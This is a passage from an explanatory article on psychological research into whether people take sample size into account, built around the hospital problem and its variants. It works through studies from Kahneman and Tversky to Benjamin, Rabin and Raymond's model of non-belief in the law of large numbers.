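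This changes how we should read the 1974 statement that the principle is not part of people's repertoire of intuitions. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky explained that a rule belongs to this repertoire when people apply it in their normal conduct, as native speakers apply grammar. They still held that many adults lack generally valid intuitions about sample size, but added that people get some of these problems right and can find the rule compelling in particular contexts. They wrote that it is correct to say people lack the intuition if having it means always following it. The squash players would have failed that test, though they would have passed a fairer one. But Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that the 1974 statement could suggest "a more general deficit than is in fact observed".

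Kahneman and Tversky also distinguished positive analyses, which explain why people give a particular wrong answer, from negative analyses, which explain why they miss the right one. Suppose a child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more water than a short, wide one. A positive analysis might cite the height of the glass, while a negative analysis would explain why it is hard to grasp that pouring the water leaves its volume unchanged.

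Representativeness is a positive analysis, in that it explains why "about the same" is attractive. According to Kahneman and Tversky, such an analysis works best when one heuristic accounts for errors across many different problems. They recommended a negative analysis when people keep breaking the same rule but make errors that no single heuristic can explain. The hospital answers look more like the second case, since the students who answered wrongly did not all make the same mistake. Kahneman and Tversky worked out a negative analysis in detail only for regression toward the mean. They began one for sample size with the squash players, who knew that large samples are more reliable but did not see that they were looking at one.

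## When do people take sample size into account?

Suppose a man says he can't understand why all nine of his grandchildren are boys. Most listeners would agree that this calls for an explanation. If he has only three grandchildren, the same remark sounds odd, because three boys could easily be chance. Both reactions are right, since by chance alone three grandchildren will all be boys one time in 8, and nine will all be boys one time in 512. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, use this example to argue that people have sound intuitions about sample size but apply them selectively.

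Children have such intuitions too. Nisbett and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who spun a pointer that could stop on any of eight colors. They asked a seven-year-old whether the pointer might miss a color in ten or twenty spins. The child said it might, and that this would happen more often with ten spins than with twenty. If the colors are equally likely, the pointer will miss at least one of them 97% of the time in ten spins and 47% of the time in twenty.

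Many of the students who failed the hospital problem probably had similar intuitions but did not use them. Nisbett and colleagues suggested that people see 60% and compare it with 50%, and that few people have concrete experience of samples of 15 to 45. Other researchers changed the question to find out what kept people from using their intuitions.

### Changes to the wording

In *Proportionality and sample size as factors in intuitive statistical judgement* (1977), the psychologists Evans and Dusoir argued that the original question was too complicated. They gave 80 polytechnic students one of four versions, with 20 students for each. Some versions asked about a single day instead of a year, and some asked about days on which all the babies were boys instead of more than 60%. These are the numbers who chose the smaller hospital:

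| Period | More than 60% boys | All boys |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11 of 20 (55%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| One day | 17 of 20 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

Evans and Dusoir left out the answer "about the same", so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and 11 out of 20 correct on the original wording is hardly better than that. Asking about one day helped most. Asking about all boys may have helped too, though a difference of three students is too small to be sure. That change also makes the difference between the hospitals far larger. A hospital with 15 births a day can expect an all-boy day about once in 90 years, and one with 45 births a day about once in 96 billion years.

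*Variations on a seminal demonstration of people's insensitivity to sample size* (Reagan, 1989) found that removing the third answer, "about the same", has a large effect by itself. Among students without training in statistical theory, 43% chose the smaller hospital when that answer was available and 75% when it was not. In the first group, 49% answered "about the same". If the second group was similar, roughly two thirds of the students who would have given that answer chose the smaller hospital instead. They may have had a weak sense of the right direction, which they could ignore when the third answer was available.

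Bar-Hillel suspected that 60% looks fairly typical of a population with 50% boys, and that people think about sample size only when a result seems unusual. She kept all three answer choices and raised the threshold to 70% and 80%. Noll and Sharma report that the smaller hospital became the most common answer at 70%.

Her result fits that explanation, but a higher threshold also widens the true relative gap between the hospitals. With exactly 15 and 45 births a day, the small hospital would average about 22 days a year with more than 70% boys, and the large one about one. With a threshold of 80%, the small hospital would average one or two such days a year, and the large one about one every 350 years. The students may have noticed the size of the difference as well as how strange the result was.

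Kahneman and Tversky accepted in 1982 that sample size affected people's answers in these experiments, which they described as having "a more transparent formulation and more extreme sample outcomes". They also cited an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which sample size had no effect even when the same people answered a series of problems. Evidently, drawing people's attention to the number of cases does not always lead them to take it into account.

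### A large sample or a large share of the population

People who trust larger samples may do so for the wrong reason. In *The role of sample size in sample evaluation*, Bar-Hillel found that people who trusted a larger sample seemed to be responding to the share of the population it covered. Some would accept a smaller sample if it covered a larger share, even when this made the estimate less accurate.

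The share of the population sampled has very little effect on a poll's precision unless that share is large. For a sample of n people drawn without replacement from a population of N, the standard deviation of the sample proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n) multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where p is the proportion in the population. If half the people in each of two places support a proposal, a poll of 1,000 people in a city of 8 million has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A poll of 100 people in a town of 1,000 covers a tenth of the population, but its standard deviation is 4.7 points.

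If people do think this way, it could contribute to the error on the hospital problem, because each hospital records every baby born there that day and a student might see the records as complete counts rather than samples. This is conjecture, and the evidence for Bar-Hillel's own proposal is mixed. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer thought her data supported it only partially, because the results of two of her problems seemed inconsistent.

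### One sample or many

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer proposed in 1997 that much of the disagreement between studies comes from a difference between two kinds of question. People have an intuition that a larger sample gives a better estimate than a smaller one, which they call the empirical law of large numbers. Sedlmeier has also called it the "size-confidence intuition", according to Gok and Goldstone (2024), in *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?*

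This intuition is enough to answer the hospital question about a single day. The share of boys at the large hospital will probably be closer to the true 50%, so a share above 60% is more likely at the small hospital. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer call this a frequency distribution task because it concerns one sample from each hospital, and a frequency distribution describes how the cases within one sample are spread over categories.

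The original question concerns a year of daily results, so they call it a sampling distribution task. They argue that to answer it, people need to know how the spread of those results depends on the number of births. The intuition that larger samples give better estimates does not directly provide this knowledge.

They tested the idea on 35 earlier studies that offered a choice of three answers. In the 29 studies with sampling distribution tasks, the share of correct answers ranged from 7% to 59%, with a median of 33%, the level expected from guessing. In the six with frequency distribution tasks, it ranged from 56% to 87%, with a median of 76%. Only one of the 35 studies, by Sedlmeier in 1994, was designed to compare the two kinds of task. It found almost the same result, with 32% correct on sampling distribution tasks and 75% on frequency distribution tasks.

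Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also collected 35 further studies of frequency distribution tasks that mostly measured something else, such as people's confidence in an estimate. People largely neglected sample size in only four of them. The median effect of sample size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.43, which is medium to large by the usual conventions. This is good evidence that people often use sample size, but it does not show that the number of samples makes the hospital problem hard.

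### Drawing the wrong distribution

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer use the same account to explain why some people expect equal variation in small and large samples. They suggest that these people produce a frequency distribution when researchers ask for a sampling distribution.

Sedlmeier asked 55 people how the average heights of many samples of Israeli soldiers would be distributed, and 56 others how the heights of individual soldiers in one sample would be distributed. Both groups answered for samples of 20 and 200 soldiers. The median distributions were almost identical in all four cases.

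Drawing the same curve for every sample size is correct for the heights of individual soldiers. A larger sample shows more accurately how much soldiers differ, but the soldiers in it do not differ less. Average heights, however, vary less than individual heights, and less still in larger samples. Someone who pictures individual soldiers when asked about averages will therefore draw a curve that is too wide and the same for every sample size.

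This explanation works less well for births. Each baby is either a boy or a girl, so the frequency distribution of one day's births has only two categories. People cannot have had this distribution in mind when they spread their estimates for 10, 100 and 1,000 births over a range of percentages.

In an experiment by Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, 21 people failed a sampling distribution task and then tried to recall it. Eleven remembered it as a question about one sample, and only three as a question about many samples. Gok and Goldstone explain such results as substitution, in which people answer an easier question without noticing the switch.

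When people answer an easier question instead, whether they get the problem right depends on which question they answer. A student who simplified the problem from a year to a single day should do well, because most people got the single-day version right. Substitution leads to the wrong answer only if the student thinks about something that does not depend on sample size, such as the chance that any one baby is a boy. The recall result doesn't show which of these simplifications people made.

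### Does the number of samples explain the difference?

The two hospital questions are mathematically almost the same. The expected count for a year is 365 times the probability for one day, so both have the same answer. Anyone who can answer the one-day question needs only that multiplication to answer the one-year question.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reply that splitting the year into 365 separate questions "is not what people commonly do". That may be true, but they infer it largely from the wrong answers it is supposed to explain. A more direct test would be to ask people about one day, then about a year, and see whether those who answer the first question correctly give the same answer to the second.

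Sedlmeier tested the simpler possibility that people misunderstand questions about many samples. He showed participants on a computer screen how samples were drawn and how their results were calculated. For the sampling distribution tasks, he also showed how the results of several samples form a distribution. People then solved 39% of the sampling distribution tasks and 73% of the frequency distribution tasks. This is evidence against the idea that people merely misunderstand the question, but each group had only 11 people.

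The comparison across studies has a further weakness, which is clearest in the post office problem from *Understanding the Effects of Sample Size on the Variability of the Mean* (Well, Pollatsek and Boyce, 1990). Men aged 18 register for the draft at two post offices, 25 a day at office A and 100 a day at office B. The national average height is 5 feet 9 inches. In one version, participants judge which office had more days in a year on which the average height was 6 feet or more. In another, they judge which office's average yesterday was closer to the national average.

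The second version replaces a year with a day, and a question about extreme results with one about accuracy. Either change could make the problem easier. The correct answer also changes from the smaller sample to the larger one, so anyone who assumes that bigger is better will get the second version right and the first one wrong.

The first version is also about an event that almost never happens. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 3 inches, the average of 25 men has a standard deviation of 0.6 inches, so an average of 6 feet is five standard deviations above the national average. Office A would record such a day about once in 9,500 years, and office B practically never. In almost any year, neither office would record one, so a student who saw "no reason to expect" more days at one office had a point. The accuracy question has a more useful answer, since office B's average would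 be closer to the national average on about 70% of days.

Well and colleagues considered whether the difference between questions about one sample and questions about many samples explained their results, and concluded that it did not. People did better on questions about accuracy and about the center of the sampling distribution than on questions about its tails, where the extreme results lie. Questions about the center also concern many samples, so on Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's account they should be hard. Well and colleagues proposed that people know the averages of larger samples tend to be closer to the population average, but don't see what this implies about how much the averages vary. In their fourth experiment, computer-assisted training improved people's understanding of sample size, but they still could not make correct inferences about variability.

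Their proposal doesn't cover everything either. The single-day hospital question is about an extreme result, yet 17 of 20 students answered it correctly. That is the cleanest comparison in favor of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer because only the period changed, but it is small, and the students had only two answers to choose from. Across all four 1977 versions, the gain from asking about one day was 30 points with the 60% threshold and 15 with all boys. Both are well below the 43 points between the medians in the review.

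An experiment by Jones and Harris in 1982 is harder to reconcile with the account. Participants compared three sample sizes and did no better on the question about one sample than on the one about many, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer acknowledge. Results also varied widely across other questions about single samples. With a simple Galton board, a device that drops balls into slots, 94% of people recognized that a larger sample would come closer to the expected proportion, but only 22% took sample size into account in a problem with counters. Handling the board beforehand roughly doubled the share of correct answers to the choice questions.

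### Later results and the reasons people give

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer concluded that Jacob Bernoulli was right that everyone has an instinct for sample size. Keren and Lewis (2000) questioned this conclusion in *Even Bernoulli Might Have Been Wrong*, a comment on Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's paper. Noll and Sharma describe several versions of the hospital problem that also suggest that asking about one sample does not reliably make the problem easy.

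Reaburn asked 26 students starting a university statistics course whether a hospital with about 50 births or one with about 10 was more likely to record at least 80% girls on a particular day. Although this version combines a single day with an extreme result, only 12 students (46%) chose the smaller hospital. Watson and Moritz asked schoolchildren whether a sample with more than 80% boys was more likely to have come from 50 children at one school or 20 at another, and 8 of 41 chose the smaller sample. Sharma asked students in Fiji whether at least 80% heads was more likely in 50 coin tosses or in 10, and none of the 13 who responded gave the right answer.

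All three results are below 56%, the lowest result among the six frequency distribution studies in the 1997 review. But the groups were small, and most of the respondents were still at school. Watson and Moritz also used the words "sample" and "random", which younger children may not have understood. Even so, six studies now seem like little evidence that people generally succeed when there is only one sample.

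Reaburn's students who chose the larger hospital explained that more births meant more girls, confusing the number of girls with the proportion. Children who chose the larger sample gave Watson and Moritz similar explanations. This confusion could explain why some participants in the original experiment chose the larger hospital, a choice that neither representativeness nor the empirical law of large numbers accounts for.

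Ten of Reaburn's students thought that the hospitals were equally likely to record such a day. Two of them argued from percentages or ratios, as representativeness would predict. The others argued that the sex of each baby is independent of the hospital and the number of births there. That is true, but it doesn't make a high share of girls equally likely in both hospitals. Students who chose correctly often reasoned from numbers of babies. The small hospital needs only 3 more girls than the expected 5 to reach 80%, while the large one needs 15 more than the expected 25.

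Schooling may even encourage the wrong answer. Fischbein and Schnarch gave their version, which asked about a year, to 98 students who had never studied probability. Older students were more likely to answer that the hospitals would record the same number of days, with the count rising from 2 of 20 students in grade 5 to 16 of 18 in college. Only one of the 98 chose the smaller hospital. Many of the youngest gave no answer, which explains part of the increase. Fischbein and Schnarch attributed the pattern to both teaching and intellectual development. Noll and Sharma add that mathematics lessons spend a lot of time on proportions, so students may see two equal percentages and assume that the question is about proportions.

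Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) report in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* that solution rates have ranged from 0% to 85% across studies. They found that people do better when the result is as extreme as possible, when one sample is much larger than the other, and when the larger sample comes first in the list of answers. The order of the answers has nothing to do with probability, so the solution rate for one version is a poor measure of what people understand.

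### The right direction but too small a difference

The choice between two hospitals tests whether people know which sample varies more, but not whether they know how much more. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2013) mathematically describes people who take sample size into account, but not nearly enough.

In their model, a person knows that half of all babies are boys but expects each sample to behave as if its own underlying rate might be higher or lower. These imagined rates average 50% and have some variance v. It follows that the person expects the share of boys in a sample of n births to have a variance of

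p(1 − p)/n + v(1 − 1/n)

The first term is the correct variance. For a single birth, the second term is zero and the person makes no mistake. As the sample grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second approaches v, so the person expects substantial variation even among very large samples. They could find it reasonably likely that 600 of 1,000 babies will be boys.

Benjamin and colleagues do not try to explain where this belief comes from. They argue that it fits many experiments in which people were less certain than the evidence justified, especially when samples were large. The belief is also compatible with the empirical law of large numbers, because people can trust larger samples more than smaller ones but still less than they should.

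The model shows how a correct intuition could produce the wrong answer to the hospital problem. If the imagined rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the person would expect the daily share of boys to have a standard deviation of about 23 points at the small hospital and 21 at the large one. The correct figures are 12.9 and 7.5. The person would know that the small hospital varies more, but could still reasonably answer "about the same".
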